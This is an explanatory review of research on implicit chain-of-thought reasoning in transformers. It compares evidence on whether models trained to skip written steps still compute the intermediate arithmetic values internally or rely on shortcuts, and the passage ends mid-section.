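# Do models trained to reason without written steps carry out the steps internally or learn shortcuts?

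## How models are trained to answer without writing out their steps

Implicit reasoning means answering a multi-step problem without writing any intermediate step. A language model that answers 12 × 34 with 408 straight away reasons implicitly, whatever happens inside it, while a model that first writes 48 + 360 reasons explicitly. Since 2023 researchers have developed several ways of training models to skip the written steps, mostly because those steps take time to generate. When the training works, the model may compute the 48 and the 360 internally, reach 408 by some other valid route, or use learned patterns that give right answers on problems like those in its training data.

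A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. It represents each token in the text so far as a vector of numbers called a hidden state. A stack of layers revises these vectors one layer after another, mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the final layer, an output layer turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model emits a token with a high score. This process, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the model appends to its input before running again. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers in this field still use because it takes little compute to train, has 12 layers, so it must compute each output token within 12 rounds of revision.

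*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) distinguishes two ways that written steps (a chain of thought, or CoT) help a model. During training, they provide supervision, because the model is corrected at every step and not only at the answer. When the model is in use, they serve as working memory, because each written token goes back in as input and later forward passes can build on earlier results. Writing out the steps also slows the model down, since each token needs its own forward pass and a written solution to a nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication takes about 246 tokens. Implicit chain-of-thought (ICoT) training still uses the steps as supervision, but the model must later answer without writing them, so its hidden states have to serve as the working memory.

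### Taking the written steps away

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work. Distillation means training one network to reproduce what another has learned, and here the teacher is a model that writes out its steps. The teacher has a hidden state at each layer for each written token, and these states form a grid. The researchers copy one state per layer along the grid's diagonal, from the lowest layer at the first written token to the top layer near the end of the solution.

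Training then has three phases. First, a student model learns to give the answer when it receives those vectors in place of its own hidden states. Second, a separate network, the emulator, learns to predict the same vectors from the question alone, one at each layer, in a single pass through the network. Third, the researchers join the emulator to the student and train both on answers only. They describe the result as "vertical" reasoning through the layers, in contrast to the teacher's "horizontal" reasoning along the text.

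The 24-layer GPT-2 Medium solved 2% of five-digit multiplications with answer-only training and 96% with distillation. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached only 10% with distillation, which suggests that a model needs enough layers for the number of steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that most later work also uses, distillation raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy only from 17% to 22%, compared with 44% when the model wrote out its steps.

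For word problems, the emulator also predicted a written token to go with each vector, so the researchers could translate its vectors back into words. Before the last phase of training, those words looked like the teacher's steps, and accuracy was 9.4%. Afterwards, accuracy was 21.9% and the words were no longer readable. When the researchers froze the emulator so that it kept imitating the teacher, accuracy reached only 13.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the emulator depart from the steps it had learned to imitate.

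In 2024 Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced stepwise internalization, which does not use a teacher. The method starts with a single model that writes out its steps. It then deletes those steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and trains the model further after each deletion. For 12 × 34, the written solution is 48 + 360 = 408. The data put the lowest digit first, so 12 appears as 2 1 and 408 as 8 0 4.

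| Stage | Question | Steps the model must still write | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

Here x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the written steps, and y is the answer. At stage 0, training minimizes −log P(y, z₁…zₘ | x). After the first s step tokens are removed, it minimizes −log P(y, zₛ₊₁…zₘ | x). Once all of them are removed, it minimizes −log P(y | x), the same objective as answer-only training. The finished model therefore has the same architecture and speed as a model trained only on answers. It differs only in its weights, because it was first trained on the written steps.

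Training this way can easily fail. Each cut makes the loss jump, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer after every cut and, about 2% of the time, remove extra tokens early to soften the next transition. On seven-digit multiplication, the model did not converge when they removed 16 tokens per pass over the data instead of the standard 8. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one solved the task and the other did not. Cutting from the end of the solution also worked much worse than cutting from the beginning. They suspect that the model can spread early steps across all the positions of the question but has only a few positions available for late steps.

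The method has worked best on arithmetic. GPT-2 Small reached 99% on nine-digit multiplication, while answer-only training gave 0% on the same task and 29% on four-digit multiplication. However, the model could not internalize all the steps of eleven-digit multiplication. Gains were smaller on the word problems in GSM8K. Mistral 7B scored 51%, compared with 38% for answer-only training and 68% with written steps. The smaller Phi-3 rose from 28% with answer-only training to 31%, compared with 74% with written steps.

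In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) later compared stepwise internalization with answer-only training in a model small enough to analyze in detail. They trained a network with two layers and four attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) on four-digit multiplication. It reached 100% accuracy with stepwise internalization but less than 1% with answer-only training on the same problems. A 12-layer version trained only on answers also stayed below 1%.

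### Latent thoughts

After stepwise internalization, a model has a single forward pass before the first token of its answer. A second family of methods restores some of the working memory as vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally the output layer converts the last hidden state into a token, which the model reads as its next input. Coconut instead feeds the hidden state itself back as the next input. A vector used this way is called a latent thought. Each latent thought requires a forward pass, as a written token does, but a few of them replace a whole written solution.

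Coconut's training schedule is based on stepwise internalization. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps (two thoughts per step on GSM8K), and the model is trained to predict the remaining text. The loss trains the thoughts only to make that text easier to predict, so a thought need not encode the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues stress that the model might therefore learn representations unlike those humans use.

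With GPT-2 on GSM8K, Coconut's latent thoughts improved accuracy only when training started with written steps and removed them in stages. Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 16.5% for answer-only training and 42.9% with written steps. With latent thoughts but no staged removal, accuracy was 14.4%, no better than answer-only training. With staged removal but no latent thoughts, it was 21.6%.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the schedule with a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the steps and the answer, while the student produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. An extra loss term pulls the student's hidden states in every layer towards the teacher's at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins. The rationale is that the teacher's state at the colon already contains information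 from the written steps, so a student that matches it must have obtained the same information without writing them.

The researchers leave the final step out of the teacher's text. If it were included, the teacher could copy the result from there, and its state at the colon need not reflect any of the earlier work. Putting the step back lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%. The 43.7% is close to the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written steps, but the gap was wider for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 55.6% without written steps and 61.6% with them.

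### Looped transformers

Another way to fit more steps into a model is to run the same layers several times. All the models named so far are transformers. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies some of its layers repeatedly to the evolving hidden states. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) writes the core of it as hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), where the block F takes the hidden states after loop r and returns those for the next loop, with the same weights each time. A block of L layers that runs R times gives a depth of R × L without extra parameters. The design goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. Huginn, a recent language model of this kind, has two ordinary layers, then a block of four that runs 32 times, then two more, according to *LoopCD* (2026). Its eight distinct layers give 132 layer applications in total.

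Coconut adds depth by adding positions to the sequence, whereas a looped model adds depth by running the same layers repeatedly at the existing positions. Looping needs no written steps in training, although some methods train successive loops to match successive steps. Sharing weights across loops does not guarantee that each loop carries out one step of an algorithm, because the same layers can act differently on different inputs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) investigates this issue.

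In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) observe that earlier latent methods fall behind written steps in models above one billion parameters, and that the gap grows with model size. Their method, LOTUS, combines loops with latent thoughts. It places blocks of blank positions between the question and answer, one block per written step, and loops the whole model over them. After the last loop, a loss term trains each position so that the output layer would assign it the matching token of the written solution. A three-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way came within one point of written steps on GSM8K. Because the loss directly trains the latent positions to match the written steps, finding readable steps there is less informative than it would be in Coconut.

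### Models that never saw a written step

Some of the most careful experiments use models trained only on questions and answers. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, so that every result is a single token. Other groups have trained small transformers on made-up facts that the model must combine. In their survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Pan, Liang and colleagues describe how such models often memorize first and generalize only after training has continued long past the point where they fit the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

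Models trained only on answers have no written procedure to learn from, so if intermediate values appear inside one, training on answers alone was enough to produce them. If a shortcut appears, it shows what training produces when nothing in the data indicates the steps. Neither finding automatically applies to ICoT models, whose training did indicate the steps, and arguments in this area sometimes extend findings from one kind of model to the other too quickly.

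### Three possible outcomes

A model that answers 12 × 34 correctly without writing any steps may follow the written algorithm, computing 48 and 360 in its hidden states and adding them.

The model may instead use a different but sound algorithm, such as working by columns. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8, the tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, the hundreds give 1 × 3 = 3, and carrying the 1 yields 408. This method never produces the row products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. It is plausible that a model would use it, since Bai and colleagues trained their model on solutions with row products like these and could read column totals from its hidden states.

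The model may instead use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar problems without computing the intermediate values a solution needs. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, and c = 4 + b. A model can ignore the variables and combine the visible numbers as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which gives the correct answer, 9. If the second equation becomes b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 must both be subtracted, so the old expression gives the wrong answer.

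| Outcome | Intermediate values | Interventions | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written algorithm | The hidden states hold the values of the written solution, earlier ones before those that depend on them | Altering such a value changes the answer to whatever the written solution would give from there | Accuracy holds when the surface pattern changes |
| Different sound algorithm | Some written values are missing, and other values sufficient for the answer are present | Altering the values actually in use shifts the answer; altering a written value may do nothing | Accuracy holds when the surface pattern changes |
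| Shortcut | The needed values are missing, or present but idle | Altering them leaves the answer alone; altering the surface cue moves it | Accuracy drops when the pattern breaks |

Tests on unfamiliar problems can expose a shortcut, but they cannot show whether a model uses the written algorithm or another sound one. Researchers who search for the written values could easily confuse a model that works by columns with one that guesses, because they would find neither 48 nor 360 in either model.

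A model that has learned a sound procedure can still fail on problems longer than those it trained on, because the procedure may need more layers than the model has. A fairer test for a shortcut keeps the length constant and breaks the pattern, for example by moving the variable behind the minus sign. Some models probably combine sound procedures with shortcuts. Bai and colleagues' answer-only model got about 81% of individual digits right but about 1% of whole products, so it had learned something real about some digits but not others.

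### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

Deciding between these outcomes requires some way of looking at hidden states, and three techniques do most of the work.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a given value from another model's hidden states. For example, the tens column of 12 × 34 totals 10, but the model outputs only the digit 0 at that position, which could also come from a total of 0 or 20. A researcher collects the hidden states h at the tens position from many multiplications and fits a vector w so that w · h is close to the true column total. If the probe then returns about 10 for 12 × 34, which was not among the problems used to fit it, the total was available in the hidden state, but the model may not use it.

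The logit lens needs no such fitting. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an intermediate layer to see which token scores highest there. For example, "The singer of 'Imagine' was born in the city of" is a two-hop question because completing it requires chaining two facts. The unstated intermediate item, John Lennon, is called the bridge entity. If "Lennon" scores highest in the middle layers and "Liverpool" in the last layer, the model has plausibly used the singer's identity to find the city. Researchers read latent thoughts in the same way. In one word problem with the answer 9, Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's thoughts into 20, 7 and 27, which are intermediate results of the solution. The lens can miss a value that the network stores in a form unrelated to its vocabulary.

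Activation patching changes a hidden state, rather than only reading it, and measures the effect on the output. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with the problem a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, whose answer is 1, and an altered copy that begins a = 6 + 4. The model is run three times. In the clean run, it processes the original problem. In the corrupted run, it processes the altered copy, and its hidden states are stored. In the patched run, it processes the original again, but with the hidden state at one chosen layer and token replaced by the stored one. The effect is the drop in the correct answer's output score between the clean and patched runs, as a fraction of the clean-run score. A large effect means that the answer depends on the hidden state at that location, and repeating the swap across layers and tokens traces the information's path through the model.

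A variation shows what the location holds. If a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5, then d is 15. Changing the lines to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10 changes a but leaves d at 15. If the network passes only the finished value of d to the next step, a swap at that point should have little effect. If the lines are instead changed to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, d becomes 9, and the same swap should have a large effect.

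## The view that trained models carry out the steps internally

According to this view, a model that learned from written steps still computes intermediate values after training has removed the text, and it takes its answer from those values. Stepwise internalization makes this plausible. When two networks of the same design are trained on the same questions and answers, only the one whose training initially included the steps learns to multiply, so its weights must have kept something from them. The strongest support for the view comes from Bai and colleagues, who examined their two-layer multiplication network one attention head at a time to find out what it had kept.

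### The running value in each column

The account starts from multiplication by columns. Call the digits of the first number a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃, beginning with the units, and those of the second number b₀ to b₃. The product aᵢbⱼ belongs in column i + j, so column k receives the sum

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the column below gives the running value

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where r₋₁ = 0.

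The last digit of the running value is the answer's digit in that column, cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10. The remaining digits are the next carry, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋. The calculation for 8331 × 5015 is as follows.

| k | Products in the column | sₖ | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
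| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 41,779,965.

The middle columns are the hard ones. Column 3 adds four products, and its carry also depends on every product in the lower columns. If the carry into column 3 had been 2 instead of 1, the running value would have been 50 instead of 49, changing the digit from 9 to 0 and the next carry from 4 to 5. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency, since a network must combine all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k to get cₖ right, and the digits it needs lie far apart in the input.

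The network was trained from scratch on 80,800 multiplications, with eight step tokens deleted after each pass over the data. After 13 passes it solved all 1,000 test problems, while a network trained only on answers still solved about 1% after 60 passes. The answer-only network quickly learned the digits c₀, c₁ and c₇ and later learned c₂, but it never learned c₃ to c₆, the digits with the longest dependencies.

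The written steps in the training data don't include column totals. For 8331 × 5015, they give the row products 41,655 and 83,310, their sum, 124,965, then a row of zeros and the row 41,655,000. If the trained network works with the column totals 19, 49 and 27, it has learned the column method rather than the written one. The defensible form of the view is therefore that such a network computes intermediate values that lead to the answer, though these may differ from the values in its training data.

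### How two layers compute it

In the first layer of this network, each attention head attends mainly to one pair of digits, aᵢ and bⱼ, at each position. The pair varies with the position, so the layer stores different pairs at different positions in the sequence. When the network is about to produce an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the few positions that hold the pairs for that digit. Bai and colleagues compare this pattern to a binary tree, with the answer digit at the root and the operand digits as leaves.

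In the example, the first 9 that the network writes is c₂. Computing it requires a₂b₀ = 15, a₁b₁ = 3 and a₀b₂ = 0, plus a carry that depends on a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₀b₀. The second-layer heads read several positions, including those of b₀, b₂ and c₀, where the first layer has stored pairs of digits. The position of b₀ holds a₂ with b₀, that of b₂ holds a₁ with b₁ and a₀ with b₂, and that of c₀ holds a₁ with b₀ and a₀ with b₁. Only the pair for a₀b₀ has no clear position, but this product has little effect on c₂, and the network may get a₀ and b₀ from pairs fetched for other reasons.

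A two-layer network cannot pass running values from column to column. Attention in the second layer reads only what the first layer has stored, so a running value that the second layer computes at one position never reaches the next. For each new column, the network has to collect again the products that determine the carry, helped only by the answer digits it has already written. It can compute every ĉₖ this way, but it does not compute each one from the one before, as a person does when multiplying by hand.

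Bai and colleagues call what the model stores "partial products", which is a slight overstatement. For the digits 3 and 5, an attention head writes a weighted sum of one vector for 3 and one for 5. That sum identifies the pair but is not yet their product, 15. The multiplication must happen in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and Bai and colleagues do not explain how.

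They do show how the network represents single digits. It uses a Fourier basis, which means that it describes each digit n by a few waves:

Φ(n) = (1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ).

One pair of waves repeats every ten digits and another pair every five, while the last term separates even digits from odd ones. This code suits arithmetic in which 0 follows 9. When Bai and colleagues projected the final hidden states into three dimensions, the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon, the odd digits on the other, and each digit directly across from the one that differs from it by five. The answer-only network showed no such shape. The six terms account for 99% of the variance in the final hidden states and 84% in the input embeddings, the vectors that first represent each digit in the network. The 84% is less impressive than it looks,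 because fitting six free coefficients to ten random numbers would on average explain more than half of their variance.

### What rests on observation and what on intervention

Much of the evidence for this account comes from observing the network without changing it. The evidence that it stores and retrieves digit pairs comes from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 held-out problems, which show where information could flow. The evidence that ĉₖ is present comes from linear probes, which Bai and colleagues applied midway through the second layer, after the last attention step. The probes recovered ĉ₂ to ĉ₆ with much smaller errors than in the answer-only network. No information can arrive from other positions after that step, so the hidden state must already contain the information that determines the digit. A column total is a natural form for that information, but the network may not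 use the total that the probes recover.

They also made two kinds of intervention. In one, they replaced a single operand digit and measured how far the score of each answer digit moved. In the answer-only network, replacing some operand digits did not move the scores of middle answer digits that depend on them. In the successful network, the scores moved as they should. This helps diagnose the failure, but it is little help in working out how the successful network works, since any method that always gives the right product must depend on the same digits.

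Bai and colleagues also intervened on training. They attached a small linear readout to two second-layer heads and added a loss term that penalized errors in predicting the running value ĉₖ at each answer position. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without any written steps, so training it to predict the running value was enough to overcome the obstacle that stops answer-only training. The new network formed a similar attention tree, although one of its heads attended to all the required digits at once. Because this network was trained to represent ĉₖ, its success does not prove that the network trained on written steps uses ĉₖ too. Activation patching could test that, but Bai and colleagues did not use it.

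Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, did use patching, but in a network that never saw written steps. They trained six-layer transformers on one million four-digit multiplications, with extra examples of problems that involve many carries. The answers began with the highest digit, so the network had to work out each carry before writing any of the lower digits. Three runs with a space between digits reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while a single run without spaces reached 1%. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space before each answer digit gives the network a position used only to prepare that digit.

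At these positions, the hidden states form a ring. After the fourth layer, the angle around the ring in the thousands column corresponds to the incoming carry. After the sixth and last layer, the states group by answer digit instead, which would be expected if the network had converted the carry into a digit by then.

To test whether the network uses the carry, they paired problems with the same column sum but different carries. For example, if the column sum is 48, a carry of 10 gives a total of 58 and the digit 8, while a carry of 5 gives a total of 53 and the digit 3. If the hidden state before the digit determines the carry, copying it from the second problem into the first should change the 8 to a 3. In the thousands column of the best model, these swaps produced the predicted digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. By the fifth layer,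 swaps at other positions had almost no effect. When they tried other differences between the carries, the digit in this column shifted by the predicted amount at least 95% of the time.

Because the paired problems share a column sum, the test cannot distinguish a swapped state that holds the carry from one that holds the carry plus the sum, which is ĉₖ. This hardly matters here, since a network that uses either one is working by columns. The result is less clear for the three columns above the thousands, where swapping the same position had only a partial effect. In at least one of them, the network first assembles the carry at the neighbouring digit's position and moves it later. The remaining errors were almost always off by one, which a slightly wrong carry would produce, but so would a small error in the circular code for digits.

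Bai and colleagues lack this kind of causal evidence. Because it comes from a deeper network with a different format and training set, it makes their reading of their own network more credible but doesn't confirm it. It also limits how widely their diagnosis applies, since a network trained only on answers can learn the column method when the format gives it somewhere to work out the carry.

### Whether the long-range dependency is a mirage

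Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers fail at multiplication because they do not learn the long-range dependencies in ordinary training. Wei (2026) disagrees in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependency comes from how researchers set up the task, as a line of digits for a network with a fixed number of layers. Wei calls the dependency a mirage because it disappears under another arrangement.

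Wei bases the argument on a construction that represents two binary numbers as a grid, in which cell (i, j) contains the product aᵢbⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally towards one edge of the grid. Along that edge, any cell holding 2 or more keeps the remainder and passes a carry to its neighbour. Each step involves only cells within a 3 × 3 block. A network with only 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. A small transformer that received the same grid also learned to predict single steps perfectly, but it failed when Wei applied it repeatedly to larger grids.

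Wei has shown that multiplication is easy to learn as a local rule, but the construction removes most of what Bai and colleagues' network had to learn. Wei's grid supplies every partial product in the right place, whereas Bai and colleagues' network must find the digit pairs in a line of text. Wei's network was trained on the correct next state for every intermediate state, and it takes about n + 2 steps to multiply n-bit numbers, while theirs has two layers. Binary carries are also simpler than decimal ones. The highest digit of a product still depends on the lowest digits of the factors in any layout. The grid carries that influence in many short moves, which Wei does not count as a long-range dependency.

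Wei accepts that the dependency is real for a transformer that reads a line of digits, the only case Bai and colleagues studied. The objection therefore refutes any suggestion that multiplication is hard for neural networks in general, but not their description of how the network works. The jump from 1% to 89% with added spaces supports Wei, since it shows how much of the difficulty comes from the format. But Wei's network is not an example of learning without intermediate steps, because it was trained only on those steps.

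### Longer chains in language models

A network can compute the many products in a multiplication in parallel, so a chain in which each value depends on the one before is a more demanding test of whether a model carries out steps. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave language models problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and asked for A. The values from E to A are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9.

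Yu compared Mistral 7B, after stepwise internalization on GSM8K word problems, with Qwen2.5-72B, a general model ten times larger that had no such training and was told to answer directly. For every layer and every step, Yu trained a probe on 1,600 problems to read that step's value from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on 400 others.

In the trained model, the values became readable in order. The probe's accuracy for each value began to rise once its accuracy for the previous value had levelled off. This happened in later layers when the problems were longer. The second value began to emerge at about layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the fourth and fifth values never appeared, and Yu concluded that the model had run out of layers. In the prompted model, the probes could read the starting value and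 the final answer, but when there was more than one intermediate value, they found little trace of those values.

Yu also reversed the order of the equations in the problems or divided every number by ten, changes that leave the reasoning almost the same. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
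| Mistral 7B, trained | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

The model with the visible steps was much worse at the task. Yu suspected that the larger model relied on experience to guess the answer. That may be right, but the probes examined only the last token. A model that reads the equations in order could compute D at the end of the line that defines it and store the value there, where Yu did not probe. The two models also differ in size and original training, so the contrast cannot be attributed to internalization alone.

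The evidence that the trained model computes step by step is suggestive, particularly the order in which the values appear, but it comes from probes, and Yu did not test whether changing an early value changes the later ones. The model may have failed at five steps because it ran out of layers, or because it had learned from word problems and bare chains of equations were unfamiliar. Reversing the equations adds no steps, yet it cut accuracy on three-step problems from 78% to 14%, and the probes could then recover only the starting value. The procedure the model had learned therefore depended on the equations appearing in the order of calculation.

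### Proofs for the parity problem

Theorists have asked why written steps help and whether a network can keep the benefit after the steps are removed. They mostly study parity, a problem in which the input is a row of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network must learn from examples which k positions count. Fewer than k of the relevant values give no information about the answer, so a learner cannot find the positions one at a time.

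Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, calculate how hard this is to learn for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. They define an interaction of order r as one where the answer depends jointly on r inputs and on no smaller set of them. With m tokens in the context, the part of the training signal that identifies the right inputs shrinks as m⁻ʳ, and the number of examples required grows as m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾. A product of two values therefore needs on the order of m² examples, and a product of four needs on the order of m⁶. Written steps keep r at 2, because each step multiplies two values that are already written out.

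If training replaces those steps with latent tokens without specifying what the tokens should contain, r rises again. In an experiment on 16-bit parity, learning took up to 314,000 training steps under this approach, but at most 33,400 when Li and colleagues trained the latent tokens to match the missing steps. The same method raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 78% to 95% on logic puzzles of three to ten steps.

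Two proofs from 2026 show that a network that has learned parity does not necessarily still compute the steps, even though the direct route is hard to learn.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, arrange the written solution as a tree. When k = 16, the lowest level has eight products of two inputs each. Each higher level multiplies pairs of results from the level below, giving four products, then two, then the answer. The first stage of training shows the whole tree. The second stage blanks out the eight lowest products, the third also blanks out the four above them, and the fourth also blanks out the remaining two. Training therefore takes log₂ k stages, or four when k = 16, while removing the steps one at a time would take 15.

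Each layer of the network computes one level of the tree. For every product, the layer's attention focuses on the two values to be multiplied and averages them. A fixed function then turns the average into the product, returning 1 if the average is 1 or −1 (the values are equal) and −1 if it is 0 (they differ). Huang and colleagues prove that, for large n and with somewhat more than n² examples per stage, a single update per stage makes the final error vanishingly small. In their experiment, which used 30 inputs, 16 of which affected the answer, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, and the attention in each layer focused on the correct pairs.

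The proof needs strong assumptions. Training adjusts only the attention weights and rounds them to whole numbers after every update. The multiplying function is fixed in advance, along with gates that let each layer update only the positions for its own level of the tree and a mask that lets each product draw only on lower levels. The blanks also preserve a position for every missing product, whereas stepwise internalization deletes those positions. The design therefore determines which layer handles which level, and training learns which values to combine. The theorem shows that gradient descent can move a known tree of steps into the hidden states. It does not cover ordinary transformers that are free to organize the computation differently, or tasks that have no such tree. Huang and colleagues note that language tasks would need some other way of dividing the steps into stages.

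Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove that training on the same problem can also produce a network that doesn't carry out the steps internally. They write the inputs as 0s and 1s, so the answer is whether the hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. The written steps give this answer for the first hidden position, then for the first two, and so on, and training removes them one at a time. After training, the single-layer network computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed zigzag function that is 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. For example, with weights of 1 on the hidden positions and 0 elsewhere, the sum is the number of ones in the hidden positions. The network is correct for every possible input but computes none of the intermediate results in the written steps.

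Removing the written steps gradually makes this possible. At each stage the network already has suitable weights for the earlier positions and has to find them for only one more. Training with written steps lets it find a direct method that it could not have found without them, and once it has the method it no longer needs the steps. So the fact that a model needed steps in training is not evidence that it still computes them. Here, too, the model's design determines the outcome, because a single layer cannot carry out a chain of steps.

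Tsilivis and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, which could learn either the steps or a shortcut, to add up to 25 numbers modulo n. The written steps were the running totals. After stepwise internalization, many four-layer networks and some single-layer ones gave the right final total, so they cannot have computed 25 running totals one layer at a time. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper, and networks with 25 layers did poorly despite having a layer for every step. The choice of modulus made no apparent difference while the model wrote out its steps, but prime moduli such as 11 and 13 were harder to internalize than 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that the networks use the factors of the modulus, for instance by tracking a total modulo 10 as one total modulo 2 and another modulo 5.

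These results are hard to reconcile with Yu's account, in which the intermediate values appear one after another in successive layers. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences drawn so that their totals were unusually skewed. Models that wrote out their steps stayed accurate on these sequences, while internalized models often failed. In the runs the researchers tracked, accuracy on the skewed sequences fell as training removed more of the steps. Extra layers helped for modulus 2 but not for 3 or 5. The researchers suspect that a shallow network has to reduce the sum of many numbers in a single step, which it does not learn to do reliably from ordinary random sequences. A network that computed each running total correctly would have given the right answer however the numbers were drawn.

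## The view that trained models learn shortcuts

On a more sceptical view of implicit reasoning, a network that answers without written steps has learned regularities in its training problems and answers correctly only while those regularities hold. The failures of Tsilivis and colleagues' networks on skewed sequences fit this view. Lin and colleagues hold it too, and they equate implicit reasoning in transformers with reasoning through shortcuts in the title of their paper. Their networks learned from questions and answers alone, so the claim applies most directly to that kind of training. However, one of their two main experiments produced a network that does seem to work through the steps internally.

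### Equations in a fixed order

Lin and colleagues trained their GPT-2 on problems of one to five steps, all modulo 23. The first line of each problem adds or subtracts two numbers, and every later line combines one new number with the previous result. To keep the network from recalling intermediate results, they dropped any test problem whose first two steps matched those of a training problem.

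When the lines always appeared in the order of calculation, the network solved every test problem of the lengths it had trained on. It also solved 99% of problems with one extra step and nearly 90% of those with two.

Activation patching suggested that the network computed the answer step by step. The researchers changed the first number and swapped hidden states between runs. The swaps had the most effect at the end of each equation, and in deeper layers for each later equation. When the researchers altered the first two equations but kept the second result the same, the effect faded between the second and third equations, which suggests that the network passes on only the finished result.

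They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes up six tokens, so a window of six hides the previous result, and with that window the network could not solve the problems at all. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached back into the previous equation. This is good evidence against the rival explanation that the network gathers all the numbers at the end and adds them up at once, which would require attention to span the whole problem.

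### Shuffled equations

In the other experiment, the training problems listed their equations in varying orders. The network still solved every two-step problem. On five-step problems, its accuracy fell to about 40%, even when the test equations were in the order of calculation. Accuracy depended heavily on how many equations subtracted the variable, as in b = 3 − a. The figures below are percentages of correct answers for equations in the order of calculation.

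| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

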